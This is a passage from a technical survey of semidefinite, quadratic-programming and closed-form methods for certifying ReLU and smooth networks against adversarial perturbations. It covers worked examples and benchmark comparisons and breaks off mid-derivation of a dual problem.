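The joint hull of a layer removes the loss from relaxing each unit separately, but describing the hull can take exponentially many constraints. As a compromise, a semidefinite relaxation links every pair of units through their products, and a solver can find its optimum in polynomial time. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced it for ReLU networks of any depth in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. Their earlier certificate covered only one hidden layer.

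### From a ReLU to a matrix

If a unit receives z and outputs y, then y = max(0, z) exactly when

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

The equation leaves only y = 0 and y = z, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. An input range l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Minimising the margin then becomes a problem with quadratic constraints and no 0-or-1 variables. This reformulation is exact, so the problem is still NP-hard.

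A step called lifting confines the non-convexity to one condition. Let v be the vector containing the number 1, the network's inputs and the outputs of all its units, and let P = vvᵀ be the matrix of all products of two entries of v. Since y² and yz are entries of P or weighted sums of entries, every constraint above is linear in P. A symmetric matrix P with a 1 in its top-left corner has the form vvᵀ exactly when it has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that w·Pw ≥ 0 for every vector w. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set but the rank-one matrices do not, so the relaxation drops the rank condition. The result is a semidefinite programme, which has a linear objective and linear constraints over positive semidefinite matrices.

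Every positive semidefinite matrix P with a 1 in the top-left corner contains the average products of the entries of some random vector whose first entry is always 1. The relaxation therefore lets inputs and outputs be random and requires each constraint to hold only on average. The first row of P contains the averages of the inputs and outputs, and the other entries show how any two of them vary together. The triangle relaxation constrains only the averages, so it cannot account for two units never receiving large values at the same time.

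### The example network in the ℓ∞ norm

Write E for the average. For each unit the relaxed equation is E[y²] = E[yz], so

E[(y − z/2)²] = E[y²] − E[yz] + E[z²]/4 = E[z²]/4.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a quantity is at most the square root of its average square. Applied to y − z/2, this gives

E[y] ≤ (E[z] + √E[z²])/2.

In the example network the two units receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Their sum is 2x1, and E[x1] is at most ε. Their squares add up to 2x1² + 2x2², and the input constraints say that E[x1²] and E[x2²] are at most ε². So E[z1²] + E[z2²] ≤ 4ε². Two non-negative numbers whose squares add up to at most 4ε² have a sum of at most 2√2·ε, and therefore

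E[y1 + y2] ≤ ε + √2·ε = (1 + √2)ε.

The margin is at least 2 − (1 + √2)ε, so the semidefinite relaxation certifies a radius of 2/(1 + √2) ≈ 0.83. The triangle relaxation certifies 0.67, and the true distance is 1. At the worst point of the triangle relaxation, both units always receive 2ε or −2ε, so E[z1²] + E[z2²] is 8ε². The semidefinite relaxation excludes this point because it limits the sum to 4ε².

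No better bound is possible, because the following matrix satisfies every constraint for ε = 1 and attains 1 + √2. Here a = (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21.

| | 1 | x1 | x2 | y1 | y2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | a | a |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | a | a |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| y1 | a | a | 1/2 | a + 1/2 | a |
| y2 | a | a | −1/2 | a | a + 1/2 |

The matrix describes a fair coin toss. On heads the input is (1, 1) and the outputs are (1.71, 0.71), whereas the real network outputs (2, 0). On tails the input is (1, −1) and the outputs are (0.71, 1.71), whereas the real network outputs (0, 2). For the first unit, y(y − z) is −0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, so the ReLU equation y(y − z) = 0 fails both times but holds on average. Multiplying every row and column except the first by ε gives the matrix for radius ε.

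Further valid constraints can exclude this matrix. Multiplying x2 + ε ≥ 0 by y1 − z1 ≥ 0 gives an inequality that is also linear in P. The matrix above violates it, because the left side equals −0.29. Equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument holds only for this matrix, so adding the constraint strictly improves the bound.

In the ℓ2 norm, the relaxation is already exact at the origin. The input constraint becomes E[x1²] + E[x2²] ≤ ε², so E[z1²] + E[z2²] is at most 2ε². The outputs therefore add up to at most 2ε on average. The certified radius is 1, compared with 0.83 for the triangle relaxation.

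### Single units and large layers

For a single unit on its own, the triangle is at least as tight as the quadratic constraints. Suppose the unit's input lies between −1 and 3 and has average 0. The chord limits the average output to 0.75, while the quadratic constraints allow √3/2 ≈ 0.87. The quadratic constraints can also lose precision on a stable unit. If the input lies between 1 and 3 and averages 2, they allow an average output of 2.12, although the unit's output equals its input. The two limits agree when the range is symmetric around zero, as in the example network. Later versions of the relaxation add the chord inequality to the semidefinite programme to get the benefits of both.

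The advantage of linking units grows with the size of a layer. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m units and random ±1 weights, by bounding the largest possible sum of the outputs within ℓ∞ distance 1 of the origin. Each unit's input ranges from −d to d, so at the origin each triangle allows an output of d/2, and the linear programme's bound is at least md/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives a bound of order m√d + d√m with high probability, because the average squares of the units' inputs add up to at most ds². Here s is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, which is only about √m + √d for a random matrix. When m = d, the linear programme's bound is therefore looser by a factor of order √d.

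### Networks trained for something else

Before 2018, fast certificates worked mainly on networks trained to make those certificates large. Raghunathan and colleagues tested their relaxation on three MNIST networks trained without it. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The PGD column is a lower bound on this share.

| Hidden layers | Trained with | PGD attack | Semidefinite | Linear programme | Gradient bound |
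| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | the gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| 500 | Wong and Kolter's dual bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| 200, 100, 50 | adversarial examples | 9% | 18% | 100% | – |

Each of the other two methods certifies well only the network trained for it. The semidefinite relaxation certifies at least 80% of the images on all three networks, and it certifies more than either of the other methods even on the networks trained for them. The first two rows also fit the explanation that the linear programme loses precision at unstable units, since on a typical input 75% of the hidden units are unstable in the first network but only 20% in the second.

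The 100% in the last row makes the linear programme look worse than it needs to. Both methods used pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic there, which hurt a linear programme badly in deeper networks. The bounds also matter to the semidefinite programme, because the constraint x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu uses them to limit how much a value can vary around its average. Without the bounds on intermediate layers, the semidefinite programme left over 90% of the images uncertified.

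Some of the uncertified images may have real adversarial examples that PGD missed. Many of these images lie close to the decision boundary, since their margin after the attack averaged 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified images.

### Other activation functions

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, extend the approach beyond ReLUs. Their method, DeepSDP, replaces each activation function by quadratic inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never have a slope below 0 or above 1, so any two units with the same function satisfy

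(yi − yj)(yi − yj − (zi − zj)) ≤ 0.

DeepSDP multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number and adds the results. The network is safe if some choice of these multipliers makes a certain matrix negative semidefinite. This condition is convex, so a solver can search for suitable multipliers.

The inequality also holds for two units in different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues found that linking units within a layer did not tighten their bounds, while linking units across layers tightened them a great deal. The example network is consistent with the first finding. For ε = 1, the left side of the inequality averages −1 in the matrix above, so the constraint already holds and adding it changes nothing.

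They tested the method on networks with random weights and 10 inputs, so there is no certified accuracy to report. These are average upper bounds on the output over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2, with average times in seconds:

| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Raghunathan and colleagues | Linear programme | DeepSDP time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 |
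| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 |
| 3 | – | 11.1 | 12.2 | 50.6 | 34 |
| 5 | – | 219 | 266 | 3,005 | 165 |

Both semidefinite bounds come within 6% of the exact value for one layer, but DeepSDP is already 24% above it for two layers. Linking all pairs of units also makes the number of multipliers grow with the square of the number of units, which Fazlyab and colleagues consider infeasible even for medium-sized networks.

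### The cost, and a solver that avoids the matrix

The lifted matrix has a row for every input and every unit. The MNIST network with layers of 200, 100 and 50 units gives 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries, while the linear programme has only one or two variables per unit. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear programme.

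General-purpose solvers use interior-point methods, which solve a large system of equations at every step. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives their running time as order n⁶ and their memory use as order n⁴ for a network with n units. A network with 10,000 units would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

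Their own solver never stores the matrix. It works on the dual problem, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. Rescale every input and output to lie between −1 and 1. For fixed multipliers, the margin plus the multiplied constraints is a quadratic function c + ½ v·Mv, where v contains the number 1 and the N rescaled values. Pick any non-negative numbers κ, one for each entry of v, and let −s be the smallest eigenvalue of M + diag(κ), or zero if that eigenvalue is positive. Each entry of v has a square of at most 1, so

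margin ≥ c − ½(sum of the κ's + (N + 1)s).

The solver improves the multipliers and the κ's by gradient steps, each of which needs the eigenvector of M's smallest eigenvalue. An iterative method finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying M by vectors, and each product takes about as much work as a few forward and backward passes through the network. Memory grows linearly with the number of units. The iterative eigenvalue is approximate and could make the bound invalid, so Dathathri and colleagues compute the final one exactly. On a large convolutional network this takes about 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for an approximate step.

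They tested the solver on 500 images per network. None of these networks had training that was meant to help verification. The table shows certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm, with the accuracy under a PGD attack as an upper limit:

| Network | Radius | PGD limit | First-order solver | Interior-point solver | Linear programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, layers of 200, 100, 50 | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 82% | 26.6% |
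| MNIST, convolutional, 10,000 units | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | – | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 10,000 units | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | – | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 20,000 units | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | – | 2.2% |

The two solvers address equivalent problems, so the gain in the first row comes from the pre-activation bounds, which Dathathri and colleagues took from CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. On a graphics processor, solving took up to 15 minutes per instance for a fully connected network and up to 3 hours for a convolutional one. The gap between the bound and the attack result is 13 percentage points for the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 31 for the larger one, and it kept growing in preliminary tests on bigger networks. Linear memory use removes one obstacle to verifying larger networks, but the bounds still loosen with size.

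### Smaller matrices, depth and splitting

The values in one layer depend only on the layer before, so a single matrix for the whole network is larger than necessary. In 2021 Batten and colleagues replaced it with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and required overlapping matrices to agree on the layer they share. The resulting programme is equivalent to the one with a single matrix. They also added the chord inequality, which makes the relaxation tighter.

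*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) starts from this version and identifies where it is loose. Written as a quadratic form, the ReLU equation y² − yz = 0 has at most one negative eigenvalue. If the relaxed solution doesn't vary in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector, the averages satisfy y(y − z) ≤ 0, and together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z this makes y exactly the ReLU of z. The looseness therefore comes only from variation in this one direction per unit.

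Let t be the component of the solution in that direction, with proven limits l and u. Lan and colleagues add the constraint E[t²] ≤ (l + u)·E[t] − lu, which comes from the chord above the parabola t² between l and u. They halve the interval, which brings the chord closer to the parabola, and solve the programme again for each half. Splitting never loosens the bounds, and in principle they converge to the exact minimum margin.

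These are certified accuracies on 100 MNIST images, with solver times per image. The radius is 0.1 in the first row, 0.026 in the second and third, and 0.015 in the last.

| Hidden layers | PGD limit | One large matrix | A matrix per layer pair | With eigenvectors and splits | β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200, 100, 50 | 94% | 82% (12,079 s) | 91% (2,036 s) | 92% (2,161 s) | 88% (8 s) |
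| 5 of 100 units | 91% | 52% (6,760 s) | 75% (1,034 s) | 80% (1,379 s) | 78% (238 s) |
| 8 of 100 units | 86% | 22% (2,148 s) | 35% (446 s) | 47% (625 s) | 69% (461 s) |
| 5 of 200 units | 96% | 76% (25,850 s) | 92% (3,180 s) | 93% (3,875 s) | 84% (190 s) |

The large matrix in the first row took about eight times the 25 minutes that Raghunathan and colleagues reported for the same network. The difference would make sense if their time covers one rival class and this one covers all nine. The first-order solver is also less dependable than one would expect from its own results. Lan and colleagues quote 84% for it on this network, a figure from Batten and colleagues, not 91%.

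The main weakness of the semidefinite relaxation is depth. Lan and colleagues cite R. Zhang's 2020 proof that it can be exact for a single hidden layer but becomes loose for several. In their table, going from five hidden layers of 100 units to eight lowers the certified accuracy from 80% to 47%, while the upper bound from attacks falls only from 91% to 86%. On the deeper network, β-CROWN certifies more images in less time, although it ran on a graphics processor and the semidefinite solver did not.

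### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds one piece of the semidefinite relaxation to bound propagation for ℓ2 perturbations, using a single extra parameter per layer. Bound propagation chooses linear bounds that hold over a box of pre-activation values. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre, so the linear bounds hold for inputs up to √n times farther from the centre than the attacker can reach.

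Suppose the inputs z of a layer lie in a ball of radius ρ around a point p, and the later layers assign coefficients c to its outputs. For any slopes g and any λ > 0, they prove that

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖p‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where φi is the smallest of ci − gi − λpi, gi + λpi and 0. They derive this from a semidefinite programme, but weak duality gives it directly. Add λ/2 times ‖z − p‖² − ρ², which is never positive inside the ball, to c·ReLU(z) − g·z. The sum splits into a separate problem for each unit, and the minimum of each is −φi²/(2λ), apart from the constant terms.

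If p = 0, the best λ turns the last term into −ρ times the ℓ2 norm of φ. With the same slopes, the chords give −ρ times the ℓ1 norm, which is up to √n times as large. Chiu and colleagues prove that no constant term can be better than theirs in this case.

In the example network, an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around the origin becomes a ball of radius √2·ε for (z1, z2). The coefficients are c = (−1, −1), and the chord slopes are g = (−1/2, −1/2), so g·z = −x1 and φ = (−1/2, −1/2). The ℓ1 norm of φ is 1 and its ℓ2 norm is 1/√2. The chords give a lower bound of 2 − ε − √2·ε on the margin, and the new term raises it to 2 − ε − ε. The certified ℓ2 radius therefore rises from 0.83 to 1, which is the exact distance, and the new bound needs no matrix variable.

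Chiu and colleagues compared certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm for trained networks, using 200 images per network and one graphics processor. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, and the last column shows the older bound from the product of the layers' stretch factors.

| Network | Radius | PGD limit | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Product of layer factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
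| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (66 s) | 0% (309 s) | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (290 s) | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% |

The last network has about 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters, far too large for any solver that works with the full matrix. A full semidefinite relaxation can still be solved on the small fully connected network. It certified 53% of the images, nearly all of those the attack failed to break, but took about 0.3 hours per image. SDP-CROWN thus loses much of the tightness on this network, and cutting planes also outperform it.

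Training kept the product of the layer factors small in all these networks, which is why such a crude bound does much better than α-CROWN here. On Weng and colleagues' networks with ordinary training, the same kind of bound was far weaker than Fast-Lin's. The table therefore shows a large ℓ2 gain only for networks with small layer factors, and the gain could be quite different with ordinary training.

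## Quadratic programmes that bound the distance directly

Most of the relaxations described so far bound the margin inside a ball of fixed radius, so finding the largest certified radius takes a search. *Robustness verification of ReLU networks via quadratic programming* (Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) instead keeps the distance itself as the objective. The relaxation is a convex quadratic programme, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and its minimum gives a certificate in the ℓ2 norm. The basic version does not need a ball or pre-activation bounds.

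### The programme

As in the linear programme, y_0 is the input that may change, and z_k and y_k are the inputs and outputs of the units in layer k. Kuvshinov and Günnemann start from the same ReLU conditions as the semidefinite relaxation: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. They keep the two inequalities and move the product into the objective:

minimise ‖y_0 − x0‖² + Σ λ_k y_k·(y_k − z_k)

subject to w·y_K + b ≤ 0, and y_k ≥ z_k and y_k ≥ 0 for every hidden layer k.

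Each layer has one multiplier λ_k ≥ 0, whose value is fixed before the solver runs.

The nearest adversarial example, together with the true outputs of all the units, satisfies every constraint. Every product y(y − z) is zero at this point, so the objective equals the squared distance. The minimum over all feasible points can't be larger, so its square root is a certified lower bound on the distance.

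Both factors of each product are non-negative at every feasible point, so raising a multiplier can raise the minimum but never lower it. If all the products are zero at the solution, the relaxed outputs are true ReLU outputs and the bound is exact. Both facts are reasons to choose large multipliers, but a multiplier that is too large makes the programme non-convex.

### How the weights limit the multipliers

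The products contain terms of the form −y·Wx, which can make the objective curve downwards. For one hidden layer with weight matrix W, the quadratic part of the objective is

‖x‖² + λ‖y‖² − λ y·Wx = λ‖y − Wx/2‖² + ‖x‖² − (λ/4)‖Wx‖².

This is non-negative for all x and y exactly when λ ≤ 4/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W stretches the ℓ2 length of a vector. In the example network, W stretches every vector by √2, so the programme is convex for λ ≤ 2.

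From the origin, that programme minimises

x1² + x2² + λ[y1(y1 − x1 − x2) + y2(y2 − x1 + x2)]

subject to y1 + y2 ≥ 2 and the ReLU inequalities. Changing the sign of x2 and swapping the two units leaves the problem unchanged. Averaging a solution with its mirror image cannot raise a convex objective, so some solution has x2 = 0 and y1 = y2. The smallest allowed output is then best, which is y1 = y2 = 1 for x1 ≤ 1, and what remains is to minimise x1² + 2λ(1 − x1). The minimum is at x1 = λ if λ is below 1 and at x1 = 1 otherwise.

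| Multiplier λ | Input at the solution | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0) | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.87 |
| 1 to 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |

Any multiplier λ between 1 and 2 gives the exact distance. For λ below 1, the certificate is √(λ(2 − λ)), which tends to zero as λ does.

The solution can also help find an attack bound. The input (0.5, 0) is still classified correctly, but the line from the origin through it meets the boundary at (1, 0), so the distance is at most 1. In a larger network the line may miss the boundary, in which case an ordinary attack can start from the solution.

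With more than one hidden layer, the multipliers compete with each other. Suppose that a second hidden layer with ‖W_2‖² = 2 follows the first layer of the example network. Minimising the quadratic part over x and y_2 leaves

(λ1 − λ1²/2)‖y_1‖² − (λ2/4)‖W_2 y_1‖²,

so the programme is convex exactly when λ2 ≤ 2λ1 − λ1². If λ1 takes the value 2, which was the limit for one layer, λ2 has to be zero and the second layer's outputs can drift away from the ReLU without any penalty. The largest possible λ2 is 1, at λ1 = 1.

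For any depth, Kuvshinov and Günnemann prove that the programme is convex if λ1 ≤ 2/‖W_1‖² and every later λ_k is at most λ_(k−1)/‖W_k‖². It is not convex if some λ_k exceeds 4λ_(k−1)/‖W_k‖², where λ0 = 1. Both limits shrink geometrically with depth when the weight matrices have large norms. If every matrix has spectral norm 3, convexity requires the fifth multiplier to be at most (4/9)^5, or about 0.017, and the first condition guarantees convexity only if that multiplier is at most about 0.00003.

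They choose the multipliers by bisection between these two limits, testing convexity at each step with a standard matrix factorisation. They do this once per network and use the same multipliers for every image and rival class.

### A search comes back with the pre-activation bounds

When the multipliers are small, the relaxed outputs of deep layers are almost unconstrained. Kuvshinov and Günnemann constrain them by adding pre-activation bounds and the chord inequality of the triangle relaxation. These constraints are linear, so the programme stays quadratic and convex.

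The added bounds hold only for inputs within some radius γ, so an adversarial example farther away may violate them. The result is still a certificate whenever it is at most γ. If the nearest adversarial example lies within γ, it satisfies the new constraints and the earlier argument applies. Otherwise, its distance exceeds γ and so exceeds the result.

If the result is larger than γ, the ball of radius γ must be safe, because an adversarial example inside it would have made the result at most γ. Shrinking γ tightens the constraints and raises the result, and the best certificate comes from the γ that equals the result. Kuvshinov and Günnemann approach this value by bisection, solving one quadratic programme per step. The full method therefore searches over a radius, although the basic version does not.

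Setting λ = 0 in the example network shows the effect of the added constraints alone. The chords then require x1 ≥ 2 − √2·γ. At γ = 1 the result is 0.59, which is a certified lower bound on the distance. At γ = 0.75 the result is 0.94, which proves that no adversarial example lies within 0.75. The result equals γ at about 0.83, the ℓ2 radius that the triangle relaxation certifies.

### The ℓ∞ version

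For the ℓ∞ norm, the objective becomes a new variable m, which must be at least the squared change of every input coordinate. The objective then has no quadratic term in the input to offset −y·Wx, and no positive multiplier keeps it convex. Kuvshinov and Günnemann fix this by adding μ times the sum of (squared change − m) over all coordinates. Each term of this sum is zero or negative, so adding it cannot raise the minimum, and the bound stays valid.

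With n input coordinates, μ = 1/(2n), and the limit on λ1 shrinks by the same factor. In the example network, μ = 1/4 and λ ≤ 1/2, and the certificate is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, compared with 0.67 from the triangle relaxation and 0.83 from the semidefinite relaxation. But an MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so λ1 can be at most 1/1,568 of its ℓ2 limit.

### Results

Kuvshinov and Günnemann tested fully connected networks with two, four and eight hidden layers of at most 50 units, and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 units. Each network had one version with ordinary training and one trained by Wong and Kolter's method. They evaluated each network on the images it classified correctly out of 120 training images. The table gives the mean certified ℓ2 radius on MNIST and the mean time per image for the full quadratic method and for Wong and Kolter's bound.

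| Network | Training | Quadratic, no added bounds | Quadratic, full | CROWN | Wong and Kolter | Time, quadratic | Time, Wong and Kolter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers | ordinary | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 6.2 s | 0.8 s |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 6.3 s | 1.9 s |
| 8 layers | ordinary | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 6.1 s | 13.9 s |
| convolutional | ordinary | 0.01 | 0.13 | – | 0.06 | 2,370 s | 143 s |
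| 2 layers | certified | 1.39 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 5.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 4 layers | certified | 0.69 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.46 | 12.5 s | 1.4 s |
| 8 layers | certified | 0.18 | 1.78 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 13.2 s | 10.2 s |
| convolutional | certified | 0.02 | 1.57 | – | 1.37 | 215 s | 49 s |

The full method has the largest mean in every row and also on Fashion-MNIST, though mostly by smaller margins there. The basic version, which avoids a search, is competitive only for the two-layer networks. On networks with ordinary training, its certificate falls from 0.37 with two layers to 0.03 with eight, and Kuvshinov and Günnemann suspect that the small multipliers in the last layers cause this drop.

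The means do not show that another method did better in some cases. On the four-layer network with certified training, CROWN certified a radius of 1.77 for half of the images, while the quadratic method certified 1.69. The tables also omit attack bounds, so readers can compare the certificates but cannot tell how close any of them comes to the true distance.

The quadratic method is also slow. On the two-layer network with ordinary training, it took nearly 70 times as long as CROWN, which needed 0.09 seconds, although Kuvshinov and Günnemann describe it as about ten times slower than competing linear methods. On the convolutional network with ordinary training, it took about 40 minutes per image.

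In the ℓ∞ norm they could also run the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, but only on the two-layer MNIST networks. These are the radii that each method certified for half of the images:

| Training | Quadratic | CROWN | Wong and Kolter | Semidefinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| certified | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.165 |

The quadratic method took about 5 seconds per image, compared with about 85 to 90 minutes for the semidefinite solver. But on the network with certified training, CROWN took a tenth of a second and certified a radius twice as large as the quadratic method did. With eight layers and certified training, the quadratic method's certified radius fell to 0.006, while CROWN's reached 0.093. The ℓ∞ version is therefore hard to recommend for images except on shallow networks with ordinary training.

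### Why the semidefinite bound is never smaller

The semidefinite relaxation can also use the distance as its objective. In terms of random vectors, as before, it minimises the average of ‖y_0 − x0‖². The constraints are that the margin is at most zero on average and that, for every unit, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z hold on average and y(y − z) has average zero.

Take any solution of this programme and replace each random quantity by its mean. The means satisfy every constraint of the quadratic programme, because all of those constraints are linear. Write q for the quadratic programme's objective. If the multipliers keep q convex, Jensen's inequality says that q at the mean is at most the average of q, so

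quadratic minimum ≤ q(mean) ≤ average of q = average of ‖y_0 − x0‖².

The last equality holds because every product averages to zero, which makes the penalty terms vanish. The right-hand side is the semidefinite minimum, so the semidefinite minimum is at least as large as the quadratic minimum for every admissible choice of multipliers. The same argument holds if the same linear constraints are added to both programmes.

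Kuvshinov and Günnemann prove that the best bound from their programme, over all multipliers that keep it convex, equals the Lagrangian dual of the exact distance problem written with one product equation per layer. For given multipliers, the dual minimises over the variables without constraints, and this minimum is minus infinity if the quadratic part can be negative. So only multipliers that keep the programme convex can give a finite bound, and for those the quadratic programme has no duality gap because its constraints are linear.

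The semidefinite bound is stronger because it has a product equation for every unit. It equals the best convex quadratic bound in which each unit may have its own multiplier. Adding a third unit to the example network that receives 10·x1 and has no effect on the scores raises the squared spectral norm of W from 2 to 102. The common multiplier can then be at most 4/102 ≈ 0.04, and the certificate at the origin drops from 1 to 0.28. With separate multipliers, the third unit's can be 0 and the other two can stay at 2, so the certificate remains 1.

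The semidefinite programme in effect optimises the multipliers separately for each image and rival class. The quadratic programme fixes them once for the whole network, which saves most of the computation time but accounts for much of the loss in tightness.

### When a single quadratic constraint is enough

The bound equals the true distance for networks with one hidden layer in which every unit outputs a quadratic polynomial of its input. The margin of such a network is a quadratic function, so the distance problem has only one quadratic constraint. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) shows that a semidefinite programme then gives the exact ℓ2 distance in polynomial time. This follows from the S-procedure, a theorem which states that the dual bound is exact for a quadratic programme with a single quadratic constraint,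 provided that some point satisfies the constraint strictly.

Take the margin 4 − x1² + x2² at the origin. Its boundary is a hyperbola with two separate branches, which is far from convex. Adding λ times the margin to the squared distance gives

4λ + (1 − λ)x1² + (1 + λ)x2².

For λ up to 1 the minimum is 4λ, so the best bound on the squared distance is 4. The certificate is therefore 2, which equals the true distance to the nearest boundary points, (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

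The same theorem applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer after a relaxation. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) bounds each ReLU above and below by quadratic functions over a ball of radius ρ. Combining these bounds according to the signs of the output weights gives one quadratic function that stays below the margin throughout the ball. The S-procedure finds the distance to the nearest zero of that function, even when the function is not convex. Since the quadratic bounds depend on ρ, the method also needs a search over ρ.

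### Two certificates without a solver

*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives formulas for two lower bounds on the ℓ2 distance.

Their simplex certificate works for networks of any depth. It is the one-region test described earlier for exact methods, which takes the smaller of the distance to the edge of the current linear region and the distance to the local decision boundary.

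The certificate's advantage is speed. On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units, it took 0.0037 seconds to compute, against 0.73 for Fast-Lin and 1.26 for CROWN. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, it took 0.039 seconds, against 12.7 and 20.7. Singla and Feizi took the Fast-Lin and CROWN times from the original papers, so differences in hardware and code may explain part of the speedup of 200 times or more.

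They did not compare the sizes of the certificates with those of competing methods. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, the same test gave slightly smaller bounds than two competing methods. The bounds are loose partly because an edge counts even when the network's linear function is the same on both sides.

The decision boundary certificate is for networks with one hidden layer. The closest adversarial example u lies on the boundary of the linear piece for some activation pattern θ, a vector of ones and zeros. The distance from x0 to u is therefore at least the distance from x0 to the hyperplane on which that linear function is zero. With output weights w, bias b and unit inputs z_i(x0), this distance is

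|b + Σ θ_i w_i z_i(x0)| / ‖w·diag(θ)·W‖.

The pattern θ is unknown, so the certificate must hold for every possible θ. Singla and Feizi replace the denominator by ‖w‖·‖W‖, which is at least as large for every θ. They then minimise the numerator with each θ_i free to take any value between 0 and 1. This problem is convex because the numerator is the absolute value of a linear function of θ. The minimum is found by keeping every negative term w_i z_i(x0), dropping every positive one, and using zero if the total is negative.

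| Input to the example network | Simplex | Decision boundary | True ℓ2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |

The decision boundary certificate looks better here because both output weights of the example network are negative, so the formula drops nothing that matters. But in Singla and Feizi's experiment, where a network with 1,024 hidden units had to distinguish MNIST digits above 5 from those below 5, the simplex certificate was much larger on every image.

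The older bound from the product of the layers' stretch factors also makes the decision boundary certificate redundant. For one hidden layer, this older bound equals f(x0)/(‖w‖·‖W‖). The choices for θ include the true activation pattern at x0, which makes the numerator equal to f(x0). Minimising over θ therefore gives the same value or a smaller one, and usually a smaller one when the network's output weights are positive.

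Singla and Feizi leave extending the decision boundary certificate to deeper networks for future work, because the numerator becomes a higher-order polynomial in θ and the minimisation is no longer convex. They tested the simplex certificate on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. The certificate stayed below the distances found by two attacks, DeepFool and an iterated gradient-sign method, as a valid lower bound must. On some images it came close to the DeepFool distance, so the true distance lies within a narrow range.

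## Curvature bounds and exact duality for smooth networks

The quadratic programme of Kuvshinov and Günnemann has a variable for every unit, and its multipliers shrink with depth because the objective must stay convex in all the variables. If the activation functions are smooth, such as the sigmoid, tanh or softplus log(1 + e^z) (a rounded ReLU), a dual problem can use the input as its only variable. The margin function f then has a Hessian (the matrix of its second derivatives), and bounds on the Hessian's eigenvalues replace the constraints on individual units. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi use these bounds to compute an ℓ2 certificate, which for some inputs is the exact distance.

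### The dual problem

Write the distance problem with half the squared distance, so that the objective has the identity matrix I as its Hessian: minimise ½‖x − x0‖² subject to f(x) = 0. For a multiplier η, the dual function is

d(η) = min over x of ½‖x − x0‖² + ηf(x).

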